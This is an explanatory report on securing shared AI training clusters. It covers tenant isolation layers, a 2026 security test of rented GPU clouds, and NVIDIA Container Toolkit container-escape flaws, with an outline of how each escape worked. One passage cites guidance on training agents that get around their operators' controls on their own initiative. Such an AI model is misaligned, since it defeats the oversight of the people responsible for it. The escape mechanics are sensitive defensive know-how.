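# Isolating AI training environments and hardening guest operating systems in training clusters

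## How a training cluster is shared, and what has to be kept apart

An AI training cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast private network so that they work as one large computer for training models. Each server holds several accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of training. A big cluster has thousands of accelerators, which are too expensive to leave idle, so many users usually share it. Universities and national laboratories divide a cluster among research groups. Companies often rent accelerators from a business called a GPU cloud, whose customers sometimes compete with one another.

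Isolation keeps each tenant (a customer or team) away from other tenants' data, code and models, and from the systems that run the cluster. To harden the operating system a job runs on, administrators remove software and privileges the job does not need and fix known flaws in what remains. The most valuable asset is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model.

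### The layers under a job

The lowest layer is the host, which is the physical server and the system software that controls it. The core of any operating system is its kernel, which allocates memory and processor time and normally handles other programs' access to the hardware. On many rented servers, the host runs a hypervisor, a program that creates virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own kernel) and keeps them apart. The guest operating system runs inside a virtual machine, and the tenant's job runs on it. Some customers instead rent bare metal, a whole physical server with no hypervisor, where the guest operating system runs directly on the hardware. On a rented virtual machine, the tenant is responsible for maintaining the guest operating system. Microsoft's *Security recommendations for AI workloads on Azure infrastructure (IaaS)* lists regular patching of the guest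 among the customer's tasks.

A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes but no kernel of its own, so all containers on one operating system share the same kernel. An escape occurs when code gets out of a container or virtual machine and runs on the layer below. Jobs also need a GPU driver, the software programs use to access the accelerator. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel with the kernel's privileges, so a flaw there can undo the separation the kernel provides.

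Two smaller computers sit beside a server's main processors. The baseboard management controller, or BMC, can power, configure and reflash the server whether or not its operating system is running. Other equipment can also have a BMC. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists one in each of the nine switch trays that link the GPUs in a rack. The data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud operators often enforce tenant separation on the DPU, because a bare-metal tenant controls everything that runs on the server's main processors.

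The control plane is the set of services that schedule jobs across servers and configure the cluster. The two dominant programs are Slurm, which comes from supercomputing and runs queues of batch jobs, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing and runs containers in small groups called pods.

A cluster also has several networks. NVIDIA's *data center architecture* guide separates the front-end network, which connects tenants to storage and the rest of the data centre, from the back-end network, which carries traffic between GPUs in different racks, and puts management on a third network. Cisco's design for a similar cluster also has three networks, but storage traffic and some management traffic share one. The back-end network gets much of its speed from remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving its kernel. Security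 controls in the kernel therefore do not apply to this traffic.

### From submission to checkpoint

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides a cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. It is the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. No later version appears to have followed by early December. The draft is a threat and gap analysis that starts from NIST's earlier guidance for supercomputers, including the control catalogue SP 800-234, identifies what is different about AI data centres, and adds basic recommendations. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a separate effort, although its list of threats includes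 supply-chain and insider attacks. Nobody can certify a cluster against a document like this, and Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the field still lacks established standards.

Training the open language model Apertus is an example of a job that passes through all four of NIST's zones. Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers trained it on the centre's Alps machine, which has 10,752 GPU-carrying chips of the type used for Apertus, four to a server. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours to train. The paper does not itself use NIST's zones.

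Sharing starts in the access zone, where users log in and data enter and leave. Guo and Tomlinson place login shells, web portals, data-transfer servers and identity checks in this zone. It also contains the cluster's internet connection, which all projects on Alps share. During the Apertus work, users launched a large web crawl from inside the centre, partly to check websites' current opt-out files. The traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, so outside internet providers raised alerts. If they had blocked the centre's public addresses, unrelated scientific projects would also have lost access to outside services.

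The researchers' launch script then goes to Slurm in the management zone, which also holds the services for identity, server configuration and monitoring. The BMCs' private network also connects to this zone. Slurm chooses the servers and checks them before handing them over. One check on Alps required at least 90% of a server's GPU memory to be available, because a defect had allowed the operating system's cached files to accumulate in that memory. The engineers wanted to prevent crashes, but a tenant worried about remnants of other people's work would also want the server to start clean.

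Labels determine which servers Slurm can choose from. The centre splits Alps into platforms for machine learning, climate research and other uses. Staff move a server between platforms by changing its group label and reconfiguring it, as they did during the Apertus campaign to meet release deadlines. The boundaries between platforms are logical rather than physical, which makes them convenient to change but also lets anyone who takes over the management zone redraw them.

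In the computing zone, a container engine on each chosen server loads the team's software image, which is roughly 20 GB. The image includes PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and Megatron-LM, which spreads a large model over many GPUs. A fully isolated container could not reach the GPUs, so as the container starts, small helper programs add the host's network libraries and its drivers for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running code on its chips, and give the container access to the hardware devices. This deliberately weakens the container's isolation, and GPU containers in general need some version of it. During training, the GPUs process their shares of the data and exchange results over the back-end network, with up to 4,096 GPUs working at once.

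The engineers traced frequent crashes to a race condition in the Linux kernel, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations. Calls to the GPU driver could trigger it. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in 2022, but three years later the newest kernel validated for Alps still lacked the fix, so the engineers put their own copy of it into NVIDIA's driver. The crashes involved no attacker, but a security fix would face the same delay, and operators have strong reasons not to change a cluster's kernel in the middle of a three-month run.

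The job reads its data from the storage zone and writes its output there. The Apertus text filled about 63 TB in some 2,800 files on a file system shared with other projects, whose activity made training speed fluctuate until the team moved its data to faster disks. Every 250 training steps, the job wrote a checkpoint to a large tier of hard disks, saving its state so that training could resume after a failure. It wrote another checkpoint shortly before its allotted time ran out, and the next job in the chain resumed from there.

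Training repeatedly saves the model's weights as checkpoints, which are easy to copy. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model takes up about 150 GB, and the centre's external connection runs at 400 gigabits per second, so at full rate a copy could leave in three seconds. Apertus was always going to be public, but a company with a secret model would have good reason to care about who can read the storage zone and who can send data out through the access zone.

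### What each way of sharing leaves in common

Operators can draw the line between tenants at different depths, and some part of the system remains common at every one of them.

| Arrangement | What separates the tenants | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs under one scheduler | User accounts, file permissions and the scheduler's allocation of servers | Login servers, scheduler, file system, networks and the operator's system software; servers pass from job to job |
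| Containers on one kernel | Partitions that the kernel maintains | The kernel, the GPU driver and the server's hardware, often including its network devices |
| Virtual machines on one host | The hypervisor | The hypervisor, processors, memory chips and firmware; sometimes a GPU |
| Whole servers | Separate hardware, plus settings on the network and storage | Switches, storage, control plane and management network; firmware, from one tenant to the next |
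| Whole clusters | Separate servers and back-end network, often a separate control plane | The operator's staff and tools, the site and its power; hardware, from one tenant to the next |

The practice of sharing a cluster through a scheduler developed in scientific computing, where users belong to known institutions and have little reason to attack each other. In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) find that this approach fits newer uses less well. They work on Isambard-AI, a national AI machine in Bristol, and write that Slurm is very good at bulk work but that batch schedulers often lack the isolation several tenants need. They kept Slurm for the largest jobs, reserved a group of servers where it would place no ordinary users' jobs, and built a Kubernetes cluster there for medical data and for hosting models.

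Kubernetes network policies filter ordinary internet-protocol traffic, but RDMA traffic bypasses them. By default, containers on the same Isambard-AI server can all access the same RDMA devices, regardless of the policies. Watson and colleagues had to install modified drivers and libraries before each container could have its own key to the back-end network. An administrator who tested the policies only with ordinary traffic would have seen them working and missed the gap.

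Containers and virtual machines can also be combined. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that uses the open-source software Kata Containers to run each pod inside its own small virtual machine. An attacker who escapes the container reaches a kernel that serves only that pod, and must also break out of the virtual machine to reach a neighbouring pod.

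In bare-metal rental, a customer rents a whole server, so no other customer uses it at the same time, but the customer gets far more control over the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson name this kind of rental as one way an attacker could reach a server's firmware, the software stored in its chips. Malicious code there can survive a fresh installation of the operating system, and the victim would be the next customer to rent the server.

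Servers can pass quickly from one user to the next. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that one late stage in training a newer Apertus model with 8 billion parameters took two hours on 32 four-GPU servers. Cleaning between users on a busy cluster therefore has to be automatic and fast, and operators face constant pressure to skip the slow parts.

A tenant with a whole cluster does not share it with the provider's other customers, but it may have customers of its own. For example, a company might rent a Kubernetes cluster and use it to sell access to its model. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* makes such a company responsible for keeping its customers apart with dedicated groups of servers, separate namespaces (named partitions within Kubernetes) and network policies, while Google secures the underlying infrastructure. This division is reasonable, but each side could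 assume that the other has closed a particular gap.

### Who distrusts whom

Guo and Tomlinson list fourteen threats and challenges. About half have little to do with separating tenants: the difficulty of running so many parts at once, the quality and origin of data, regulation, denial of service, malicious prompts, chips that silently compute wrong answers, and training across several sites. The others bear directly on isolation: escapes from virtual environments, attacks between tenants, insiders, compromised suppliers, firmware, weaknesses in the accelerators, and an attack surface that keeps growing while AI makes attacks cheaper. Guo and Tomlinson do not estimate how likely each one is, but they count firmware among the most significant.

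One tenant might steal another's data or weights by escaping from a container or by using a side channel, an indirect trace such as timing or memory use. Guo and Tomlinson add that a tenant can do harm without reading another tenant's data, by hogging shared resources or manipulating power and heat.

A tenant also has reason to be wary of the operator. Encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but a processor normally needs unencrypted data to compute on, and whoever controls the host can read its memory. Watson and colleagues describe the secure tenancies planned for Isambard-AI as opaque to the host system. Containers alone cannot guarantee that against an administrator with full control of the server, so without further hardware protection, tenants have to trust the administrators to keep to an agreement. That may well be enough for medical researchers working with a public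 university, but a company whose main asset is its model weights might want more.

The operator cannot assume that a tenant's code is harmless. Tenants bring their own software, as the Apertus team did, and they need close access to GPUs and fast networks to use them. An escape by one tenant threatens the operator and all the other tenants, so the operator and its honest customers share an interest in keeping tenants isolated.

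Guo and Tomlinson describe part of this as a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data and applications private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators want to protect the data centre from both. The phrase comes from *Confidential Computing for AI*, a white paper in which NVIDIA presents its own hardware as the solution. The description is fair, but it fits serving finished models better than training them. A bank that sends customer records to another company's model on a third company's servers faces two parties it may not trust. A laboratory that trains on rented machines is usually both tenant and model owner, so the dilemma involves only the laboratory and the operator, unless the training data belong to somebody else.

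Besides those three parties, the model itself can cause trouble. During early training, a language model only predicts text and takes no actions. In later stages it may act as an agent, running code and using tools for long stretches, and Guo and Tomlinson count such agents among the insiders. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that get around its operator's controls without an attacker or operator telling it to. Such an agent starts inside the tenant's own environment, perhaps with the tenant's credentials, so even perfect isolation between tenants would not protect the laboratory training it. The laboratory also needs boundaries within its own share of the cluster and some control over what can leave that share.

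## A 2026 test of 32 rented GPU clusters

A customer who rents part of a cluster usually has to take the provider's word that other tenants cannot get in. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which staff of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data-centre industries, tried to see outside the clusters that providers had lent them. Neoclouds are newer GPU clouds that specialise in AI, and their customers now include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

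### How the test worked

The tests ran from April to July 2026, and SemiAnalysis published the article on 30 August. The testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and, less closely, many other providers that rent out single machines. The tests were part of ClusterMAX, the firm's rating system for GPU clouds. In earlier rounds the testers had mainly checked whether software was up to date, but this time they also ran full security audits.

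The testers tried only software flaws that had already been described publicly, in some cases more than three years earlier. The other problems were configuration mistakes. They could usually find a problem just by comparing a cluster's software with the vendor's fixed version or checking its settings. They reported their findings to the providers before publication and allowed 90 days for a fix. No deadline expired, although for some fixes the testers relied on the provider's written confirmation. When a provider was slow to respond or became hostile, the testers told its customers and investors.

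On some clusters, the testers could see information about other tenants through open management networks, badly configured storage or monitoring tools. They escaped from containers at several providers. They could also see other customers' machines over some InfiniBand networks, a common type of back-end network. At least one server had an open path into the DPU that was supposed to keep tenants apart. At one provider, the testers combined several weaknesses to run code in another tenant's environment.

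Nanos and colleagues do not count how many providers had each problem, so they publish no figure to support the "most" in their title. They also leave most of the providers unnamed. The clusters may not be typical, because the providers supplied them for grading and so had a reason to hand over good ones. Haste could also have made some clusters worse than usual. One provider blamed a missing network key on the rush to deliver machines it had not finished setting up.

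SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in alarming findings, because it sells research on GPU clouds and the article previewed its next ratings report. Still, a provider could easily refute a false result, since the checks rely on public flaws and standard tools. After an earlier round, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding, arguing that it could hurt the brand and that engineers had since fixed the problem. By saying it was fixed, the team effectively admitted that the problem had existed. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test. The survey is good evidence that these failures happen at commercial GPU clouds, but weak evidence of how common they are.

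### Separate control planes on shared servers

The most serious case involved Kubernetes. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster consists of a control plane and worker nodes, the servers that run tenants' pods. The control plane includes an API server that receives commands, a scheduler that picks a node for each pod, and a database called etcd that holds the cluster's settings and secrets such as passwords. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts and stops containers on the control plane's instructions.

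The provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster inside a larger one. Each tenant gets its own API server and can create namespaces and install extensions without affecting other tenants. But CNCF's *Understanding Multi-tenancy* (2025) explains that such a virtual cluster has no network or nodes of its own. A component called the syncer copies the tenant's pods and secrets into a namespace on the larger host cluster, which runs the pods. In vCluster's "shared nodes" arrangement, pods from different tenants can run on the same server, and all tenants depend on the same host control plane.

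From inside their own tenancy, the testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, the labels on nodes and the servers' physical resources. This was only metadata, but it showed that servers moved between tenants without a fresh installation, so the testers kept looking. They soon found three more weaknesses:

- **Old software.** Everything on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the GPU Operator, which installs and manages NVIDIA's drivers and related software across a Kubernetes cluster. Attackers could look up the flaws that vendors had fixed since then.
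- **No working default-deny policy.** Kubernetes lets every pod contact every other pod unless a network policy forbids it. A default-deny policy blocks all such traffic except the connections an administrator explicitly allows. Without one, a tenant can contact another tenant's internal services, which may not ask for a password because their owner expects only friendly callers.
- **Publicly reachable kubelets.** The kubelet on every node had a public internet address. A kubelet can run commands inside the containers on its node, so anyone whose requests it accepts can do the same. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* gives its default authorization mode as one that allows every authenticated request, and counts anonymous requests as authenticated if the kubelet accepts them at all. An administrator or installation tool therefore has to choose something stricter.

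Together these gave the testers three possible ways to steal credentials or run code across the tenant boundary. They built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. To avoid accessing another customer's data, they asked the provider for a second tenancy and broke into it from the first.

One of the real tenants on the cluster was a company that serves open AI models to the public. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. If a user's coding assistant ran commands from those answers without asking, the attacker could also have reached the user's computer. The company's customers would have had no contract with the GPU cloud and probably would not have known that it was involved.

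The weaknesses were all ordinary, and fixing any one of them would have made the attack harder. Nanos and colleagues emphasize the underlying design more. They call a design bad if a single mistake, such as an unpatched flaw or a wrong setting, immediately exposes one tenant to another. On shared nodes, a tenant who escapes from a container reaches a server that may also be running other tenants' pods.

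### Giving each tenant its own nodes

The remedy is to give each tenant its own control plane and its own servers. vCluster calls this arrangement private nodes, and it also gives each tenant separate network and storage plug-ins. A server needs a token to join. An attacker who escapes from a container finds only that tenant's work on the server. Kubernetes does not control everything between the servers, so the provider must also put each tenant on a separate virtual network.

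NVIDIA supplies chips to GPU clouds and also rents capacity from them, and it publishes the conditions it expects them to meet. NVIDIA (2026) requires a separate Kubernetes control plane for each tenant, running outside the tenant's own cluster and on different nodes from the tenant's jobs. A tenant with full control of its worker nodes therefore does not control the machines that manage them. The document also forbids any arrangement that lets one tenant observe another, and it requires a firewall or private link in front of every API endpoint, with no public internet access by default. The provider in the SemiAnalysis case would have failed both of these requirements.

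Default-deny policies still matter on private nodes, because a tenant may have several teams or customers of its own. The policies also need testing, since a configured policy does nothing unless the cluster's network plug-in enforces it. The simplest test is to try to connect to a machine that the policy should block. On a training cluster, the test has to include RDMA traffic, which such policies did not cover on Isambard-AI.

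The provider fixed its cluster, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following the documentation, but only after SemiAnalysis followed up several times over a few months.

The company behind vCluster replied on 10 September with *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), which argues that the provider ignored explicit advice to use private nodes for outside customers. The company says shared nodes suit a business whose own teams largely trust one another. Its current documentation supports this. *Choose a worker node model* describes the choice as a security boundary decision that an operator cannot change after deployment, and a guide on vCluster's website warns against putting untrusted tenants on a shared kernel.

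The product's history makes the provider's mistake easier to understand. Private nodes only became generally available in August 2025, and the software on this cluster was more than two years old. If that included vCluster, the installed version did not have private nodes. vCluster's *Configuring a Tenancy Model*, a documentation page for one version, lists shared nodes as the default and offers no way to migrate to another type later. To switch, a provider that had accepted the default would have had to build new clusters for its existing tenants.

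vCluster acknowledges that it designed the product in 2021 for use inside large companies. CoreWeave, now one of the biggest neoclouds, also used shared nodes in an early service, and later spent years building its own Kubernetes service because it needed stronger separation. SemiAnalysis had criticised that early service in March 2025.

vCluster has a clear commercial interest in this argument, since it sells tools for running private nodes. vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* presents its products as a way to improve a provider's rating and points out that SemiAnalysis names vCluster in the security criteria. SemiAnalysis also contacted the company before publication and brought it in to advise the provider. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that providers need this product. The advice itself does not depend on vCluster, however: a provider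 can give each tenant an ordinary Kubernetes cluster on its own servers, and NVIDIA's requirements do not mention vCluster.

### A monitoring key that could read everything

Another provider made a mistake in its monitoring. Clusters need constant monitoring because a faulty GPU or a slow disk can hold up a whole training job. This provider collected measurements with Prometheus, a widely used monitoring database, and displayed them as charts in Grafana, where customers could log in to check their own machines.

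The testers' Grafana dashboard showed their own four servers and a machine that belonged to someone else. They reported this, and the provider started working on the display. The testers then found that Grafana got its data with a Prometheus key that could read every tenant's measurements and logs. Only the dashboard limited what each customer saw, so anyone with the key could bypass that limit by querying Prometheus directly.

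When the testers did so, they found records from every other tenant, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The records showed how busy each GPU was, how full each directory was, project and pod names, and the number of requests that models were serving. Some described the customers of companies reselling the provider's GPUs. Nanos and colleagues report that the provider patched the intelligence agency's exposure within a week.

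This information would be useful to a competitor or an attacker, even though it included no copies of models or training data. GPU activity over several weeks could show when a laboratory started a large training run and whether the run kept failing. Project names could reveal unannounced work, and a list of pods and servers would help an attacker choose a target. The testers also noticed administrative web consoles on other tenants' servers that may have had a known flaw, but they did not test for it.

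Providers can fix this by enforcing the boundary where the data are stored. Each tenant's dashboard should use a credential that can read only that tenant's records, or the provider can run a separate database for each tenant. A mistake in the dashboard then produces an empty chart instead of another tenant's data. The provider's engineers need to see the whole cluster to find faults, but they can use a different credential and keep it out of any system that customers touch.

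NVIDIA asks for the same thing more generally. Every role should have only the permissions its job needs, with limits on the actions it can take and the resources it can reach. These requirements also apply to the provider's staff. Providers must log what staff do on production systems and require two people for high-risk actions. One of the clusters SemiAnalysis tested fell far short of that standard, because a single key belonging to the provider gave full administrator access to every server.

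### Checking software against minimum versions

Outdated software contributed to the Kubernetes case, and the testers also found it at well-rated providers. To make it easier to spot, SemiAnalysis publishes a list of the oldest acceptable version of each product, including drivers, container software and firmware. It works out these versions every day from hardware and software vendors' security bulletins.

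A free audit tool detects whether it is running on a Slurm cluster, a Kubernetes cluster, a virtual machine or a bare-metal server, or inside a container, then compares the installed versions with the current list. For anything too old, it gives the version to install and links to the bulletin that explains why. The audit takes a few minutes, so a customer can run it on the first day and again during a long rental.

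Microsoft's Azure had a Gold rating at the time, the second-highest tier. In one comparison, it passed all four checks of CUDA, Docker, runc (the program that starts containers) and network card firmware. A provider with a Bronze rating failed all four. It ran Docker 29.1.3, which had a high-severity flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-41567, that could let a malicious container run code as administrator on the host. Version 29.5.1 fixes the flaw.

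Azure did worse on the GPU driver, which was below the minimum in the Slurm and Kubernetes environments that SemiAnalysis tested. An outdated driver can matter more than an outdated ordinary program because the driver has kernel privileges. One company's services can evidently be up to date in one layer and behind in another, so a customer learns little from the provider's name alone.

The SemiAnalysis tool works from the customer's side, so it cannot inspect the provider's switches, management network or shared control plane, and it would not have caught the Prometheus key. Version numbers can also mislead. The Alps engineers, for example, repaired NVIDIA's driver without changing the kernel's version number, so a check of that number alone would have missed the repair. For one flaw in NVIDIA's container software, the tool avoids this problem by running a test container and observing what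 happens.

Only a few providers had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Nanos and colleagues consider this too slow now that AI models can help turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack. Their statistics give mixed support for the idea that AI has changed security. The number of new CVEs had surged across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole, but had not clearly risen in NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. However, the danger of a monthly cycle depends more on how quickly someone can exploit a known flaw than on how many new ones appear, and the afternoon's work on the Kubernetes cluster suggests that this can take much less than a month.

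Providers can learn about flaws before the public does by joining NVIDIA's embargo programme. SemiAnalysis reports that the GPU cloud Vultr joined after receiving its feedback.

Some of the delay is outside providers' control. NVIDIA requires providers to scan regularly, prioritize flaws that attackers are already using, and name a person responsible for each fix that affects customers, but it leaves deadlines to individual contracts. As a customer, it also expects to be able to postpone ordinary maintenance for at least two weeks, though a provider can cut the notice to minutes in an emergency. When a customer asks for a postponement, the provider has to decide whether the flaw is serious enough to interrupt the customer's run.

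### The September ratings

SemiAnalysis published its full ratings on 23 September. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) covers 77 providers and rates only 19 of them Bronze or better. CoreWeave and Nebius share the top tier, Platinum. Google Cloud and Oracle hold Gold, and Azure dropped to Silver.

Security is one of ten criteria, which also include price, reliability and storage, so Azure's lower rating does not show that its security got worse. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* also describes the ratings as relative, so a provider can earn a medal by doing better than its competitors without meeting a fixed standard of isolation. The biggest AI laboratories do not rely on the ratings for security. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the provider at most read-only access to their systems.

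## Container escapes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Customers who share servers, unlike those who rent whole ones, often rely on containers to keep other tenants out. If their containers need GPUs, they usually depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, open-source software that connects a container to its server's GPUs. Between 2024 and 2026, the toolkit had at least five serious flaws. The worst let a tenant take over the server just by choosing the contents of a container image, the packaged files from which a container starts.

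### How a container gets a GPU

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes running under restrictions that the kernel enforces. Namespaces give those processes their own view of files, other processes and the network. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use and which hardware devices they can open.

To start a container, Docker passes the user's request to containerd, which handles images and networking. containerd calls runc, which creates the namespaces and control groups and then starts the tenant's program.

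Part of a GPU's driver runs in the host's kernel, and the rest is a set of libraries that the job loads. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that NVIDIA can change the interface between the two parts in any release, so their versions have to match. A tenant who builds an image cannot know which driver version the server will have, so the toolkit mounts the host's driver libraries in each new container. They then appear among the container's files without being copied.

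NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the traditional way of giving a container access to GPUs. The toolkit's runtime, a thin wrapper around runc, adds a hook to the container's description and passes the result to runc. This hook is a program that runc runs after creating the container but before starting the tenant's program. It reads which GPUs the container should get, then calls a helper that mounts the device files and libraries. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025), a study of scheduling for short GPU jobs, found that this adds more than 1.5 seconds per container, a negligible delay for a training run.

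The hook needs administrator ("root") rights on the host, because a tenant's container must not be able to mount host files by itself. Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that the container is only partly built when the hook runs. The files chosen by the tenant are already in place, but some of the finished container's restrictions do not apply yet. Privileged host code is therefore handling the tenant's files, and a mistake in that code can give the tenant the host's privileges.

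### The flaws of 2024 and 2025

Wiz found the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. Some images carry their own CUDA libraries for compatibility with other driver versions, and the toolkit mounted these libraries in a second place inside the container. It checked where each file path led but did not check again before mounting, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A malicious image could change where a path led between the check and the mount, so that the toolkit mounted the host's entire file system inside the container.

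The container could read the host's files but not change them. However, those files included the socket that local programs use to control Docker, and a read-only mount does not stop a program from using a socket. Wiz used the socket to start a second container with full privileges and took control of the host. Wiz also found that the flaw worked at several cloud providers, and at some of them an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants.

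NVIDIA's *Release Notes* recommended version 1.16.2 to all users for its critical security updates, but NVIDIA's security team later found that the fix was incomplete. Wiz withheld its technical details while NVIDIA worked on a second fix. The remaining vulnerability became CVE-2025-23359, which SystemTek's notice describes in almost the same terms as the original, with a crafted image still able to reach the host's file system. Administrators who had promptly installed the first fix remained exposed until version 1.17.4.

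The next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler to exploit. Wiz, which describes it in *NVIDIAScape*, reported it to NVIDIA at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. The flaw was in a different hook, which also dealt with CUDA compatibility. Hooks of this type inherit environment settings from the container image unless their developers prevent it, and some of these settings determine which code a program loads when it starts. An image could therefore make the hook load the tenant's code and run it as root on the host.

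*CVE-2025-23266* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA's fix stops the container's settings from reaching the hook. Operators who could not update immediately could switch the hook off. The same update fixed a second flaw, CVE-2025-23267, in which another hook mishandled file links in crafted images. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* rates the second flaw at 8.5.

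Wiz estimated that CVE-2025-23266 could affect thousands of organizations. It published no supporting count and sells tools for finding such flaws, so the figure is best read as a rough guess at how many organizations depend on services that use the toolkit. GCVE (2025) reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025 but rated the possible technical impact as total. The attack arrived inside a container image, so it could affect servers that were not reachable from the internet, and servers that ran strangers' images were the most urgent to patch.

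### Old and new escapes in 2026

Nanos and colleagues tested GPU clouds at least nine months after the fix and found that the flaw still worked at several of them. Their test image contained a library that left a record if the privileged hook loaded it. Where the hook loaded it, the testers gained root on the machine running the container.

That machine was itself a virtual machine, which kept this escape from reaching the physical server. The testers did not try to break out any further, so the test doesn't show how well the virtual machine would have resisted a determined attacker. Root access to the virtual machine also exposes everything else inside it, including any other tenant's containers.

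Docker had a similar flaw in a part unrelated to GPUs. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41567* (2026) describes the flaw, which SemiAnalysis found at a Bronze-rated provider. When a user uploads a compressed archive to a container, Docker's background service runs a program to decompress it. Docker did two steps in the wrong order, so the service took that program from the container's files instead of the host's and ran it with the service's root privileges. A malicious image could therefore supply a fake decompression program.

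The flaw scores 7.2, and an attack works only if somebody uploads such an archive. This condition is easy to meet on a cluster where tenants can upload archives themselves. Besides updating, operators can accept only trusted images or block the upload function, according to *CVE-2026-41567* (2026).

The toolkit itself had another serious flaw in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a time-of-check to time-of-use race, the same kind of mistake as in 2024, that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Its severity score is 8.5. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the flaw's publication date as 1 July.

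### Whether patched containers are enough

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit's security record does not support a guarantee of isolation, but some designers treat an up-to-date container as a sufficient boundary. *GPUnion* (2025) describes a system for sharing GPUs across a university campus and says that its Docker-style containers, which use the toolkit, guarantee security and isolation. In the table, "CDI" is the Container Device Interface, a newer way to connect devices. The version information comes from the sources above, the AI vulnerability database AVID, and AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*.

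| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Toolkit up to 1.16.1 in its default configuration; not with CDI | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Toolkit before 1.17.4 in its default configuration | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Toolkit up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only with CDI | Toolkit 1.17.8, GPU Operator 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-41567 | Docker Engine before 29.5.1 | 29.5.1 |
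| CVE-2026-24260 | Toolkit up to 1.19.0, GPU Operator up to 26.3.1 | Toolkit 1.19.1 |

Wiz's post lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected by CVE-2025-23266, but its upgrade instructions are for users of earlier versions. AhnLab lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version.

Current software would have stopped every container escape the SemiAnalysis testers reported, because they used only published flaws. But an attacker may know about a flaw before it is published. NVIDIA had Wiz's report on CVE-2025-23266 for about two months before publishing its bulletin, and during that time even fully updated servers were vulnerable. Servers with the incomplete fix for the 2024 flaw were also vulnerable even when fully updated.

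Updates can also be hard to prioritize. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* reproduces the release notes for the version that fixes CVE-2026-24260. The notes list seven changes and identify none as a security fix, so an operator who judged urgency from them could easily have postponed the update. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its own standards for that flaw. Linux distributors may add further delay. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for libnvidia-container* (2026) records a SUSE package update for CVE-2024-0132 on 16 February 2026, well over a year after Wiz found the flaw.

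GPUnion also verifies each image's checksum and keeps a list of approved base images. A checksum can show that nobody has altered an image, but not that the original was harmless. These measures may be reasonable on a campus where administrators know the users. For tenants who are strangers, Wiz advises designers to assume that a container flaw exists and add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. The repeated failures in one small piece of software support that advice.

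### Hardening containers that share a kernel

The Container Device Interface removes some of the risky code. A file lists the devices, libraries and settings a container needs, and the container software adds them during its normal set-up. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.0* shows that NVIDIA made this the default in version 1.18.0 of the toolkit, which generates the list as each container starts. The job gets the same driver and devices as before, so it should keep all its GPU features and train at the same speed.

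Using CDI avoided the code behind CVE-2024-0132 but did not protect against CVE-2025-23266, which affected only CDI users in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. NVIDIA's *Overview* still lists a set of CDI hooks among the toolkit's components. Even a toolkit without flaws would leave the tenant sharing the host's kernel and GPU driver.

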